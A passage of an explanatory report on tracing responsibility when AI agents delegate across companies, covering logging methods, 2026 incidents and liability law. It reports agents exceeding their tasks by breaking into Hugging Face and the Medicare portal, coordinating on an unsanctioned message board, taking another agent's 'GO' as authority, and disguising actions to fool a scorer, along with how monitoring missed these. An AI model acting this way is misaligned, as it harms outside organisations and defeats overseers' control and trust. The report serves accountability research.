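To test the method, Mishra and Sharad simulated 10,000 users and 100,000 agents. In one type of task, agents read from several tools in parallel. In another they passed work to each other, and in a third they made repeated attempts. Mishra and Sharad ran each type 3,000 times and compared the identifiers with three ways of regrouping ordinary logs: by technical identifiers, by time window, and by a mixture of the two that resembles current security practice. For each method, they counted how many groupings fitted the log and measured what share of a delegation's actions it recovered.

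Regrouping by technical identifiers typically recovered only 6% of a delegation's actions on the parallel tasks, which had typically broken into 35 disconnected pieces, and 4% on the repeated tasks, which had typically broken into 55. Time windows recovered far more, but left thousands of possible groupings for tasks that passed between agents. The exact comparison is unreliable because the paper's results table gives a median of 10,856 possible groupings for time windows, while its text assigns that figure to technical identifiers. The share recovered is also a generous measure, since a method that puts every action in one group recovers everything.

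The delegation identifiers scored perfectly, leaving one possible grouping and recovering every action. This was almost guaranteed, because the correct answers came from the same gateway that attached the identifiers, and the scores cover only actions that passed through it. Mishra and Sharad acknowledge that the result holds "by construction" and present the experiment as a measure of how badly the alternatives do.

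In the simulation, the gateway covered 80% of tool calls. If each call independently had an 80% chance of being covered, a delegation with 20 calls, the fewest in the simulation, would be completely covered only about 1% of the time.

The method at least adds little overhead. In a small trial with real software and about 70,000 recorded events, it added 247 bytes to each 341-byte record and delayed 95% of calls by less than 0.3 milliseconds. Mishra and Sharad expect more overhead at full scale. They also estimate that an investigator's search would take one to three operations, compared with five to 14 for ordinary logs.

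In the server-parts purchase, the identifiers would show that A and B were both working under the buyer's original delegation. If B's channel to C ran through the gateway, they would also show that B contacted the broker at 10:05, which would make impersonation less likely. But the gateway doesn't store message contents, so the investigator still couldn't tell whether B passed on the limit.

If B's channel bypassed the gateway, the record would have no entry for it. Mishra and Sharad suggest comparing the record with a list of the tools an agent should be using and treating a listed tool with no entries as a warning. This may reveal an agent that avoids an approved tool, but it won't identify an unlisted channel.

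### Where a vendor's interface is closed

*Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (Solozobov, 2026) proposes a protocol for recording what agents ask of each other and why. Each agent would log the task it received, the rules it checked, its reasons for choosing a tool or sub-agent, the work it passed on and its output. Shared identifiers would link each agent's record to the next. With such a log, the investigator could read B's instruction to C.

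The protocol stops working at a vendor's closed interface. Many sub-agents are commercial services, and a customer cannot force the vendor to reveal a model's reasoning, its checks on constraints or its confidence. Solozobov therefore claims improvements only for chains in which every agent is open to inspection or built to produce compatible records. Even then, Solozobov judges that the protocol would make four of six kinds of evidence partly available and none fully available. These claims are based on analysis, and nobody has yet tested the protocol.

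How much an investigator loses at a vendor's interface depends on what the vendor supplies. If it supplies only a language model, the customer can still log everything sent to and received from the model, so only the model's internal workings are hidden. If it supplies an agent that delegates to other agents, several steps in the delegation chain may be hidden.

Solozobov suggests that vendors could adopt common standards for these records, or that customers could put a wrapper around the interface to log behaviour visible from outside. A wrapper around C would have recorded B's message and C's reply, the two entries missing from the buyer's log. It would not show why C spent too much, but the buyer might not need to know that to claim its money back.

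Responsibility can sometimes be attributed without a protocol for linking agents' records, although Solozobov argues that this is "structurally impossible". The method that Chen and colleagues tested identified the right agent 54% of the time even without inputs or metadata. In the purchase, the surviving entries are enough to clear A.

### Can a model explain what happened?

The buyer could ask B what it told C. If B's stored context still includes the message, the buyer should read the message directly. If the message is gone, B will have to construct an answer from what remains, including A's instruction to spend at most $10,000. B might well reply that it passed the limit on, whether or not it did.

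Solozobov warns that models can explain their output afterward by citing rules that had no effect on it. Such explanations need support from records that software produces mechanically, such as the result of a spending check. For the missing hop, a log entry showing that B's outgoing message failed a budget check would be much stronger evidence than B's assurance that it stayed within the budget.

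Reasoning recorded while an agent works is more useful, though it may not match what the model actually did. Reid and colleagues still consider it one of the best tools for understanding an agent's decisions, because the model uses that text to work out its response. In Xu and Gao's test on the text-game runs, removing the recorded reasoning cut the rate at which the three models found the faulty step from 56–59% to about 11–15%. This drop probably overstates the reasoning's value in ordinary failures, because the inserted errors were so conspicuous that a simple word-based classifier could find every one from the reasoning alone.

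The same study has some evidence on text written later to fill a gap. Xu and Gao had DeepSeek V4 Pro fill in the empty steps after each error with reasoning based on the task and the earlier steps. The added reasoning was plausible but did not help the models find the error. GPT-4.1's accuracy fell by 4.2 points, which could be chance, and Claude Sonnet 5's fell by 9.0. This is only indirect evidence about a missing hop, because the faulty step itself was still in the record.

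Re-running B would give the buyer better evidence than asking it. Chen and colleagues recovered missing inputs for one of the Who&When failures by running the original system again. The buyer could give B the same message from A 100 times and check what it tries to send the broker. If B drops the limit in 40 runs, a mistake by the buyer's own agent is a plausible explanation. If B never drops it, the buyer has better grounds for pressing the broker.

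Re-running B requires the model version, instructions and memory that B had at the time. Even then, B's output can vary between runs, so a re-run shows what B tends to do. The buyer also cannot re-run C without the broker's help. To find out what B wrote at 10:05, the buyer still needs a copy of the message, and the broker may have the only one.

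## What happened in real cases where agents acted outside monitored systems?

In July 2026 two companies had to compare records to find out whose agents had caused harm, much as the buyer and the broker would. Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, had found an intruder in its systems but did not know who was behind it. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had found agents misbehaving in its own research systems but did not know where else they had been. Four days after Hugging Face announced the break-in, the companies realised they were investigating the same incident.

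Three weeks before that attack, another OpenAI agent had broken into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. As far as is known, nobody noticed for almost two months. We can compare the cases by asking who noticed first, how long it took to identify the developer, which records settled the matter, who learned of it and when, and who had to answer for it, and to which forum.

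### The attack on Hugging Face

The agents were taking OpenAI's cybersecurity test of what its models can do. Each was supposed to work alone and without internet access. Between 11 and 13 July, agents from this test broke into part of Hugging Face's production systems. They obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. According to findings quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), the only customer content they reached was five datasets that appeared to be connected with such tests.

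Hugging Face was the first to notice the intrusion, in the week of 13 July, through a group of related security alerts. The company uses a language model to sort its alerts. It disclosed the attack publicly on 16 July and had also reported it to law enforcement. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributes the whole attack to an autonomous agent system, but says the company did not know which model powered it.

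By then Hugging Face had a log of more than 17,000 events showing what the intruder had done. It first tried to analyse the log with commercial AI models, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company switched to GLM-5.2, a model it could run on its own machines. It says the analysis then took hours instead of the usual days. Its later post, *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, reconstructs about 17,600 actions. This detail helped with causal attribution, but the company still could not name the organisation behind the agents.

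OpenAI did not suspect its own agents either. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later a security alert flagged unusual use of credentials inside OpenAI's research systems, but at first nothing linked it to Hugging Face.

OpenAI's August technical report explains how its investigation and Hugging Face's became connected. On 20 July, OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files that agents had stored in an account at an outside service. They contacted Hugging Face to have the credentials replaced and learned that it had already replaced two of them after the break-in. In its own investigation, Hugging Face had also found the same storage account and the name of an OpenAI server. OpenAI publicly disclosed its involvement on 21 July, five days after Hugging Face's announcement, according to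 The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

The credentials alone would have been weak proof, since two different intruders can steal the same password. The server name was also ambiguous, because OpenAI might have been another victim of the same attacker. Together with the shared storage account, they made any other explanation unlikely. But the companies made the connection only because OpenAI got in touch about credentials that needed replacing. If OpenAI had deleted the stored files without looking through them, Hugging Face might have taken much longer to learn who the intruder was.

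### The warnings OpenAI already had

The agents had been communicating for two months before the attack. On 12 May, during a training run, an agent that needed a scientific database file left a note on an internal server asking other agents to upload it. The next day, other agents found such notes and began leaving their own, turning the server into a message board. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using the board and agents reaching the internet when they were not supposed to.

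On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to the cybersecurity test and the message board, but on-call staff advised that the test did not need to be stopped. On 5 July, after the agents' activity had brought the server down, responders followed up a second alert and found a serious compromise. They took the server offline and reported a software flaw to its vendor the next day. Tests resumed on 7 July, and by 8 July agents had set up a new message board.

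OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the leaders responsible for the July response did not know about the message board or understand its significance. Yet responders had identified the board on 27 June, and another team had seen it in May. This is the problem of many hands inside a single company. OpenAI had the records, and some of its staff had understood part of them, but the people who could have kept the tests switched off didn't have that information.

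OpenAI admits that it should have responded faster to some of the early signals. Its new rules specify when staff must escalate a concern, which teams must respond and who can stop a run. For the most severe alerts, responders are expected to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

The company also had software that reads agents' recorded reasoning for signs of trouble, but it was not running on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate may be too favourable, because OpenAI improved its monitoring with this incident in mind. An alert would also have helped only if OpenAI had responded to it better than it did to the one on 27 June.

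After OpenAI understood what was happening, it took days to stop everything. On 20 July responders disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. By 23 July staff had reported shutting down all work involving the main model's family. They then found another version still in use and stopped it on 29 July, ten days after the alert.

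### Delegation that no principal authorised

OpenAI let three outside researchers study the agents' behaviour. Two were from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one was from Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on the new board between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

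Agents on the board handed work to each other on a large scale. One acted as a coordinator and sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Agents that accepted its assignments often passed parts of them on. Of 30 randomly chosen agents, nine had received work from the coordinator, either directly or through other agents. Because the sample is small, the true share could be anywhere from about 15% to 50%.

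The agents also treated each other's messages as permission. One agent hesitated because its instructions did not ask it to attack Hugging Face. Another posted "GO" on the board with a six-minute deadline, and the first continued, writing in its reasoning that "GO authorization" had arrived. No person at OpenAI had given either agent that authority, so an investigator tracing the delegation chain would find an agent at its start instead of the principal who would normally be there.

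It can also be hard to tell whose task these agents were doing. Some put their own tests at risk to run experiments for the group. An experiment might have started with an agent's own decision, a request from the coordinator or a suggestion from a third agent. This made little difference to which principal was responsible, because OpenAI ran all the agents. If they had belonged to six companies, each company could have argued that its agent was working for another company's agent.

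All of this falls under what Reid and colleagues call singular governance, the tier where attribution should be easiest. They also observed that nobody had yet seen agents build or take over shared infrastructure at scale, but the board is now an example.

Some of the records were false. In about 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues evaluated, agents disguised some of their actions, though only on a small scale. The agents were trying to deceive the automated scorer, which they wrongly expected to check how they had reached their answers. In the cases the researchers saw, the agents' reasoning never mentioned deceiving people. An investigator who relied on the false records would still be misled, so a company needs some records that its agents cannot alter.

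Investigators with access to the same material also described the cause differently. OpenAI says the agents attacked Hugging Face largely to find solutions to their tasks, and Fortune (2026) reported the same motive. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked, and less to steal answers. The accounts overlap, since OpenAI also says that many agents already had the answer they needed and continued because of the scorer. But a developer that accepts OpenAI's explanation might hide the answers more carefully, while one that accepts Wijk and colleagues' explanation would also examine what agents believe about their scoring.

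No single agent's decision explains the attack. Over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack joined in, and a few refused on ethical grounds. Removing one participant would probably have changed little, but removing the coordinator or the agent that first found working credentials might have changed a lot.

### The Medicare portal

In the Medicare case, one agent exceeded its task, and the published timeline shows no delegation to other agents. OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending. It tried and failed to get non-public data from a government health institute, then turned to the Medicare portal. Early on 19 June in Australia (18 June in the United States), it gained access to the portal and retrieved both public and non-public data.

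In November, the Australian government tabled in parliament nearly 100 pages of emails and text messages that show what followed the intrusion. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives the dates. OpenAI's security team had documented the intrusion by 12 August, 54 days after it happened, during a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". The company emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, on 10 September, 29 days later and 83 days after the intrusion.

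The email went to an address for cybersecurity tips from the public, and staff first saw it almost 36 hours later. It described a "security vulnerability" that a model had identified. It also said that the model had read parts of internal files and created a small test file on the server, but a busy reader could have mistaken it for an ordinary bug report. Services Australia confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September. The prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity coordinator learned of the incident nine days after OpenAI sent the email. The public knew by 24 September, when *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reported the government's announcement.

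OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had an earlier opportunity to raise the matter when he met Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, on 1 September. The intrusion did not come up, according to *Culmea ironiei*, a Romanian report by Antena 3 based on Guardian Australia's coverage.

Nobody had to search for the developer, because OpenAI found the intrusion in its own records. But this meant that Services Australia at first had only the word of the company whose agent had broken in. OpenAI said in its email that its review had found no evidence that the agent had opened patient records, which may well be right. The agency's analysts then began their own investigation, almost three months after the intrusion.

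### When an outside tester runs the agent

In both cases OpenAI developed and ran the agents. Developers also have outsiders test their models, which can split responsibility. According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, OpenAI has said that incidents involving the UK AI Security Institute and Irregular, a company that tests the security risks of AI models, were separate from the Hugging Face attack.

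Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its Claude models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) dates the earliest test to April, at least three months before the disclosure.

If a contractor sets up a test badly and the agent enters a real company's systems, the setup and the agent's behaviour both contributed. The contractor can correct the setup and stop the run, but only the developer can retrain the model. Each is also likely to hold records that the other lacks.

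METR's proposals for investigating such incidents, as The Decoder describes them, would require records from both the contractor and the developer. Investigators would need to know the test conditions and the active safeguards, which the contractor may know best, and whether particular training runs had encouraged the behaviour, which only the developer could show them. METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggests that a narrower one could establish the basic facts sooner.

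Someone needs to tell the victim much earlier. A developer may assume the contractor will do it, while the contractor waits for the developer's permission. One sentence in a contract could settle this by naming who must tell an affected outsider and how quickly.

### Detection, attribution and disclosure compared

The table treats the first message board as a separate case, because OpenAI's staff discovered it weeks before the attack on Hugging Face.

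| | First message board at OpenAI | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | Agents communicated without permission from 12 May | Agents broke in, 11–13 July | One agent broke in, 19 June |
| Who noticed first | An OpenAI team, around 26 May | Hugging Face, in the week of 13 July | OpenAI, by 12 August |
| Time before anyone noticed | About two weeks | Two to five days | Up to 54 days |
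| Time to identify the developer | None, as OpenAI ran the agents | Four days from the victim's announcement | None once OpenAI found the run |
| Records that settled it | A network alert that responders traced to a test | Matching credentials, a server name and a storage account | OpenAI's records of old runs |
| Whom OpenAI told | The server's vendor, about a software flaw, on 6 July | Hugging Face on 20 July, the public on 21 July | Services Australia on 10 September |
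| Forum | OpenAI's own management | Outside researchers, on agreed terms | A parliamentary committee, on 6 October |

Hugging Face saw the harm but could not identify the agent's developer. In the Medicare case, OpenAI could identify the agent as its own as soon as it looked, but the portal's owner had apparently noticed nothing, so it had no reason to ask. A short attribution time is therefore a poor guide to how soon a victim can get an explanation.

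OpenAI told Hugging Face on the day it found the connection, but took at least 29 days to tell Services Australia. Hugging Face had already gone public and called in the police, so silence would have been risky for OpenAI, while Services Australia wasn't looking for anyone. Two cases from one company can't establish that this explains the difference in timing, but such an incentive would be a good reason not to leave notification to the developer. According to LBC's *Australia to create regulator after OpenAI agents broke into a government website*, OpenAI and Anthropic told the Australian parliament in October that they could currently decide for themselves whether to report such breaches, and would welcome a legal duty to do so.

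### Who had to explain themselves

OpenAI has explained the Hugging Face attack at length, and much of its account is unflattering. The outside researchers did some of what Bovens expects of a forum. They spent a total of six days at OpenAI, received over a thousand unredacted transcripts and took no payment.

But OpenAI could remove non-public information from the researchers' report. The researchers say that, except where they noted it, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. Their scope excluded how OpenAI had run its own investigation and what remedies it planned. They could publish a judgement but had no power to impose anything on the company.

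Other forums have that power. Hugging Face complained to law enforcement before it knew who was responsible, and its chief executive later said he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent. Schneier asked why the United States was not charging OpenAI under US computer-crime law. Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation into the breach in September, as Axios reported in *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (2026).

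The Medicare case came closer to Bovens's definition. At the hearing on 6 October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, admitted to members of parliament that the company's response had not been good enough and that it should have told those affected much sooner. When an MP asked whether OpenAI had used AI to write its notification email, Kwon said he did not think so but offered to check. Days later, Guardian Australia reported that the legal and security teams had used AI for parts of the wording and formatting, and that people had reviewed the final text. This discrepancy, though small, shows why a forum needs to be able to check the answers it gets.

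The government had to answer questions too. It tabled its correspondence after Senator Fatima Payman requested it, which is how the public learned that OpenAI's warning had gone unread for a day and a half.

So far the consequences for OpenAI in Australia have been mostly political. The Australian Federal Police said in November that it had received no formal report of a crime, had not opened a criminal investigation and saw no need for further action at that stage. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that the government has accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review but has not released the full review. The government plans a safety regulator that can impose penalties, and intends to introduce legislation in 2027.

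Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said that the recommendations include mandatory reporting of misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents. But the published text only recommends that officials consider time limits for reporting, with no rule or start date, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026).

### From tests to ordinary deployments

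A handful of incidents cannot show how often agents act outside monitored systems in ordinary use. The Hugging Face attack came from an unusual test in which OpenAI had switched off safeguards that it applies to public products, and many tasks may have been impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. When OpenAI later ran the test with ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software, the tendency to compromise infrastructure fell more than 100-fold in some cases.

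That is encouraging for ordinary deployments, although it is the developer's own measurement on one kind of task. The behaviour also began in more ordinary settings than a hacking test. The agent that left the first note in May was missing a file. A few days earlier, another agent had tried to get around its restrictions because it could not open the links in a spreadsheet task. The Medicare agent was researching public spending. Office workers often run into missing files and closed databases, and they will give agents tasks that run into the same problems.

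The incidents are also a biased sample, because the public hears of one only if a victim notices and speaks up or a developer searches its records and discloses what it finds. Hugging Face had a security team that could reconstruct thousands of automated actions. OpenAI had detailed transcripts of its agents' reasoning and could review a very large number of past runs. A retailer whose agent damages a supplier's database may have neither such a team nor such records, so the detection and attribution times in the table are probably shorter than most companies could achieve.

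None of these cases resembles the purchase of server parts, where authority passes from one company's agent to another's. On the message board, agents delegated a lot of work, but all of them belonged to OpenAI. The Medicare agent entered another organisation's systems but delegated nothing. The cases are good evidence that a company can miss what its own agents are doing, even when it has the records. They provide much less evidence about disputes in which several companies each authorised part of the work and have reason to blame one another.

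## Who is answerable under current law?

In the server-parts purchase, the supplier wants $14,000 and the buyer says it authorised only $10,000. A court would first ask whether the buyer and supplier have a contract, and it may be able to decide this without the missing messages between the buyer's agent B and the broker's agent C.

### Does the contract bind the buyer?

American law allowed software to make contracts long before language models existed. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law from 1999, covers "electronic agents", meaning programs that act without a person reviewing each step. Every state except New York has adopted it, according to the law firm Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. The central rule is section 14. The Massachusetts Legislature's *Section 14*, one state's version, allows two parties' electronic agents to form a contract even if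 no person knew what the agents were doing or reviewed the terms.

The buyer therefore can't avoid the contract just because no employee saw the order. A court can find the intention to contract in how each company set up and used its software. But section 14 leaves ordinary contract law in place, including the rules on mistake, and doesn't settle whose contract the software made. The federal E-SIGN Act has a similar rule, which applies only if the electronic agent's action is legally attributable to the party that the contract would bind. In this case, the order was placed by C, which belongs to the broker.

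Whether the broker's order counts as the buyer's depends on authority. In the law of agency, an agent is a person or company that acts for someone else. Software is neither, so a court would most likely treat B as the buyer's tool and C as the broker's. B's message would then be the buyer's, and the broker would be the buyer's legal agent. Some legal scholars would apply agency rules to the software itself, according to Srinivasan's June 2026 post for the Berkeley Technology Law Journal, but they mostly consider one principal directing one agent.

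An agent has actual authority to do what the principal's words or conduct lead it to reasonably believe it may do. If B wrote "at most $10,000", the broker had actual authority to spend only up to that amount. If B left out the limit, the broker could reasonably have believed that $14,000 was acceptable, and the buyer's unspoken wish to spend less wouldn't limit the broker's authority.

Apparent authority protects an outsider when the principal's own words or conduct lead the outsider to reasonably believe that the agent has authority. The supplier might show that the buyer had named the broker as its purchasing representative on a marketplace, or had paid for three earlier orders of this size without complaint. C's own statement that it was acting for the buyer wouldn't be enough, since an agent cannot create its own authority. But if the buyer gave the impression of authority, a private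 limit that the supplier had no reason to know about wouldn't remove the apparent authority.

These rules give different results for the three accounts of what happened in the gap:

| What happened between B and C | Can the supplier hold the buyer to $14,000? | Who probably bears the overspend? |
|---|---|---|
| B left out the limit | Yes, because the broker had actual authority | The buyer |
| B passed on the limit and C ignored it | Only if the broker had apparent authority, or the buyer later approved the order | The broker |
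| Someone impersonated B | Only if the broker had apparent authority, or the buyer later approved the order | The broker, unless the buyer's carelessness let the impostor in |

If C ignored the limit, the broker is probably liable whether or not there was apparent authority. If there was, the buyer has to pay the supplier but can claim its loss from the broker. If there wasn't, the supplier can claim from the broker, because someone who makes a deal in another's name normally guarantees that they have authority to do so. If the buyer learns the price and installs the parts anyway, a court may treat that as approving the order, which can undermine the buyer's case.

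If the broker had apparent authority, the supplier can win without anyone finding out what B told C, but the buyer and the broker still need the missing messages to settle who bears the $4,000. If the broker had no apparent authority, the supplier has to prove actual authority from those messages, which it never received.

An automatic receipt would help only a little. Under the same model law, a receipt shows that a message arrived, but doesn't by itself show that its content matched what the sender sent. The buyer therefore couldn't tell from the broker system's receipt whether B's message included the limit. A court can't exclude a log merely because it is electronic, but whoever relies on it must still show that it is genuine.

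### Who pays when someone is hurt?

Courts in many American states don't allow negligence claims for purely financial losses from a bad deal, so the overspend is a poor test of negligence law. A case in which somebody suffers more than financial loss is a better test.

Suppose a homeowner's assistant, made by company X, asks heating company Y's agent to adjust a boiler. Y's agent gets the pressure setting from an agent that company Z developed and runs. The setting is too high, the boiler leaks, and the repairs cost €9,000.

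To win a negligence claim, the homeowner generally has to show that a company owed a duty of care, breached it, and so caused the damage. California law makes everyone responsible for injuries they cause through a "want of ordinary care or skill", according to the digest of the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025). Y may have been careless if it let its agent apply any pressure that another agent suggested. But negligence requires fault, so the claim fails if X, Y and Z all took reasonable care, even with a complete record.

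The California Legislature's *Civil Code section 1714.46* (2025), which Assembly Bill 316 added from January 2026, bars a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The section doesn't create a new right to sue, so a Californian homeowner would still have to prove negligence or some other ground. Defendants can still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault. Y couldn't argue that its agent chose the pressure by itself, but it could still argue that Z's agent supplied the figure. That second argument is much harder to answer when the messages between the two agents are missing.

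### Europe's new rules on defective software

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) gives the homeowner another route that doesn't require proving carelessness. It makes manufacturers liable for defective products and expressly counts software as a product. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law, and it covers products put on the market or into service after 8 December that year. The 1985 directive continues to cover older products.

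A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. A court must consider the reasonably foreseeable effects of other products likely to be used with it, including products that connect to it. An agent that accepts dangerous settings from other agents could therefore be defective even if its own code works as its developer intended. If Y built the agent only for its own use, Y still counts as its manufacturer.

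The homeowner normally has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. The directive makes this easier in several ways. Suppose the homeowner sues Y and provides a boiler log showing that the pressure rose immediately after Y's agent connected. If the log makes the claim plausible, Y has to disclose relevant evidence it holds, such as its agent's messages to Z's agent. The court can limit the disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, protect Y's trade secrets, and require Y to present the evidence in a form the homeowner can understand.

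If Y fails to disclose evidence it has, the court presumes that its agent was defective. If Y discloses everything and the case is still excessively hard to prove, the court can presume the defect, the causal link or both, as long as the homeowner shows that each thing presumed is likely. Y can rebut any of these presumptions with its own evidence.

These rules work best when somebody kept a record. The disclosure duty covers only evidence at the defendant's disposal, so if Y never logged its agent's exchange with Z's agent, Y could argue that it had nothing to disclose. That could give companies a reason to keep poor logs, though the presumption for cases that are excessively hard to prove may weaken it. The directive mentions technical or scientific complexity "in particular", so missing records might count as a difficulty too, but national courts will have to decide this.

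Under the European Union directive, if X and Y are both liable for the flood, the homeowner can collect the full €9,000 from either. If Y pays, it can try to recover a share from X under national law. Y can't reduce what it owes the homeowner by showing that a third party also contributed to the damage. The homeowner therefore doesn't have to work out each company's share, though X and Y may still need detailed records to settle it between themselves.

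It is less clear how far Y is liable for Z's agent. Manufacturers are liable for defective components that they integrated into their product, or allowed others to integrate or connect. If Y chose Z's service in advance, that rule could fit well. If Y's agent found Z's agent in a public directory during the job, Y might deny that it authorised the connection.

None of this helps the buyer of the server parts, a company that overspent. Only natural persons, or those who act for them or take over their claims, can claim compensation. The damage must be death, injury, harm to property that the owner doesn't use exclusively for professional purposes, or the loss of non-professional data. The directive also doesn't cover free and open-source software that its developers supply outside a commercial activity, or a company that merely uses an agent somebody else made, although national negligence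 law might.

### Who must keep records and report incidents?

The EU's AI Act requires companies to keep logs before anything goes wrong, but only for high-risk systems. These include AI for uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, and AI in regulated products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. An agent that buys server parts is unlikely to be high-risk, so these rules probably wouldn't require the buyer or the broker to keep its messages.

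For high-risk systems, Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires the technical ability to record events automatically. Article 19 requires the provider, the company that develops the system and puts it on the market, to keep those logs for at least six months. Article 26 puts a similar duty on the deployer, roughly equivalent to an operator. Each company has to keep only the logs under its own control, and none of these articles requires companies to use a shared identifier to link their logs. Two companies could therefore comply fully and still be unable to show which entries belonged to the same task.

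A deployer must also monitor the system. If the deployer has reason to think the system poses a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must notify the provider or distributor and the authorities, and stop using the system. Agent Liability EU's unsigned *EU AI Act Article 73 Serious Incident Reporting Deployer Guide* points out that reasonable grounds for concern are enough to trigger this duty, so the deployer cannot wait until it has proved which agent was at fault.

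None of these duties applies yet, because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. The Annex III date had been 2 August 2026, and the postponement came into force less than a week before it.

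Under Article 73 of the European Union's AI Act, a provider must report a serious incident to the national authority as soon as it has established a causal link between its system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. Serious incidents include deaths, serious damage to property or the environment, and breaches of fundamental rights. The usual deadline is 15 days after the provider or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of the incident. The deadline is 10 days for a death, and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider can send an incomplete report first. It must then investigate, and must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that might affect later findings about the cause.

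Article 73 began to apply on 2 August 2026, but it applies only to high-risk systems. The amended dates in the European Union's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application* don't change when Article 73 starts, but they postpone the section that classifies systems as high-risk. It is therefore unclear what Article 73 covers at the moment, and the duty probably has little practical effect before December 2027.

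A different reporting duty has applied since August 2025. Providers of general-purpose models that the Act classes as posing systemic risk must report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office. But a provider may know nothing about what another company's agent did with the provider's model.

### Does incident reporting assume one system at fault?

The European Commission published draft guidance on Article 73 of the AI Act in September 2025. It took comments until 7 November, according to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents* (2025). The Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) aims, among other things, to give authorities early warning of harmful patterns and to make providers, and to some extent users, take responsibility for their systems.

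In *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents*, Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz (2026) object that the draft guidance assumes a single system and a single event. They cite pricing algorithms in Germany's fuel market, which reacted to one another until prices rose, without explicit coordination. They also cite the "Flash Crash" of 2010, when automated trading systems wiped nearly a trillion dollars off share prices within minutes. They want the guidance to recognise harm that comes from interactions between systems or builds up over several events, and to let outsiders and whistleblowers report it.

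Their criticism applies more strongly to the draft than to Article 73 itself. The Act's definition of a serious incident includes one that an AI system causes "directly or indirectly", and providers must report an incident even if a link to their system is only reasonably likely. Suppose an emergency-room triage agent asks another company's triage agent for a second opinion, and a patient dies after being given low priority. Once the duties apply, both providers might have to report the death, even if neither system would have caused it alone.

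But Article 73 doesn't require the two providers to investigate together or exchange logs. Each can see only its own system, and each may sincerely believe the other system was to blame and there is nothing to report. The authority could then receive two partial accounts, or none. Better guidance could tell providers to report when their system was one of several plausible causes, and to name the other systems involved.

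The fuel example would probably not be reportable even if the rules covered incidents involving multiple systems, because higher petrol prices are unlikely to count as a serious incident and ordinary pricing software is unlikely to be high-risk.

### What Singapore asks of companies

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), is more direct about agents from different organisations. IMDA launched the framework in January 2026 and published version 1.5 in May, after feedback from more than 60 companies. The framework is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*.

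IMDA starts from the position that the organisations deploying agents, and the people overseeing them, remain accountable for the agents' actions. It acknowledges that accountability is difficult when several companies are involved. Agents that cross organisational boundaries are harder to test, especially if one company cannot inspect the other's system. Current identity systems also work poorly when an agent acts for several people or creates sub-agents.

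IMDA mostly advises companies to decide in advance, through their contracts, who is responsible for security, performance and data protection. It also recommends asking outside providers to disclose how their agents handle data, to give each agent its own identity, and to log its tool calls. If a provider won't do this, IMDA suggests finding another one, building the agent in-house, or giving the agent less to do. In one of the framework's case studies, the pharmaceutical company MSD goes further and by default confines any agent built into a vendor's software to that vendor's systems.

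If the buyer had followed this advice, B would have had its own identity, a record of whose behalf it was acting on, and authority that it normally couldn't pass on. The buyer might also have had a contract with the broker specifying who pays when an order exceeds the limit. IMDA's weakest recommendation would let a company tie an agent's identity to a supervising agent instead of a person or department. Nobody would then be answerable for the agent unless the supervising agent's own identity could be traced to a person.

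The framework doesn't specify how two companies should divide a loss their contract doesn't cover. A court might still use the framework as evidence of what a careful company does, which could help someone suing a company that kept no logs.

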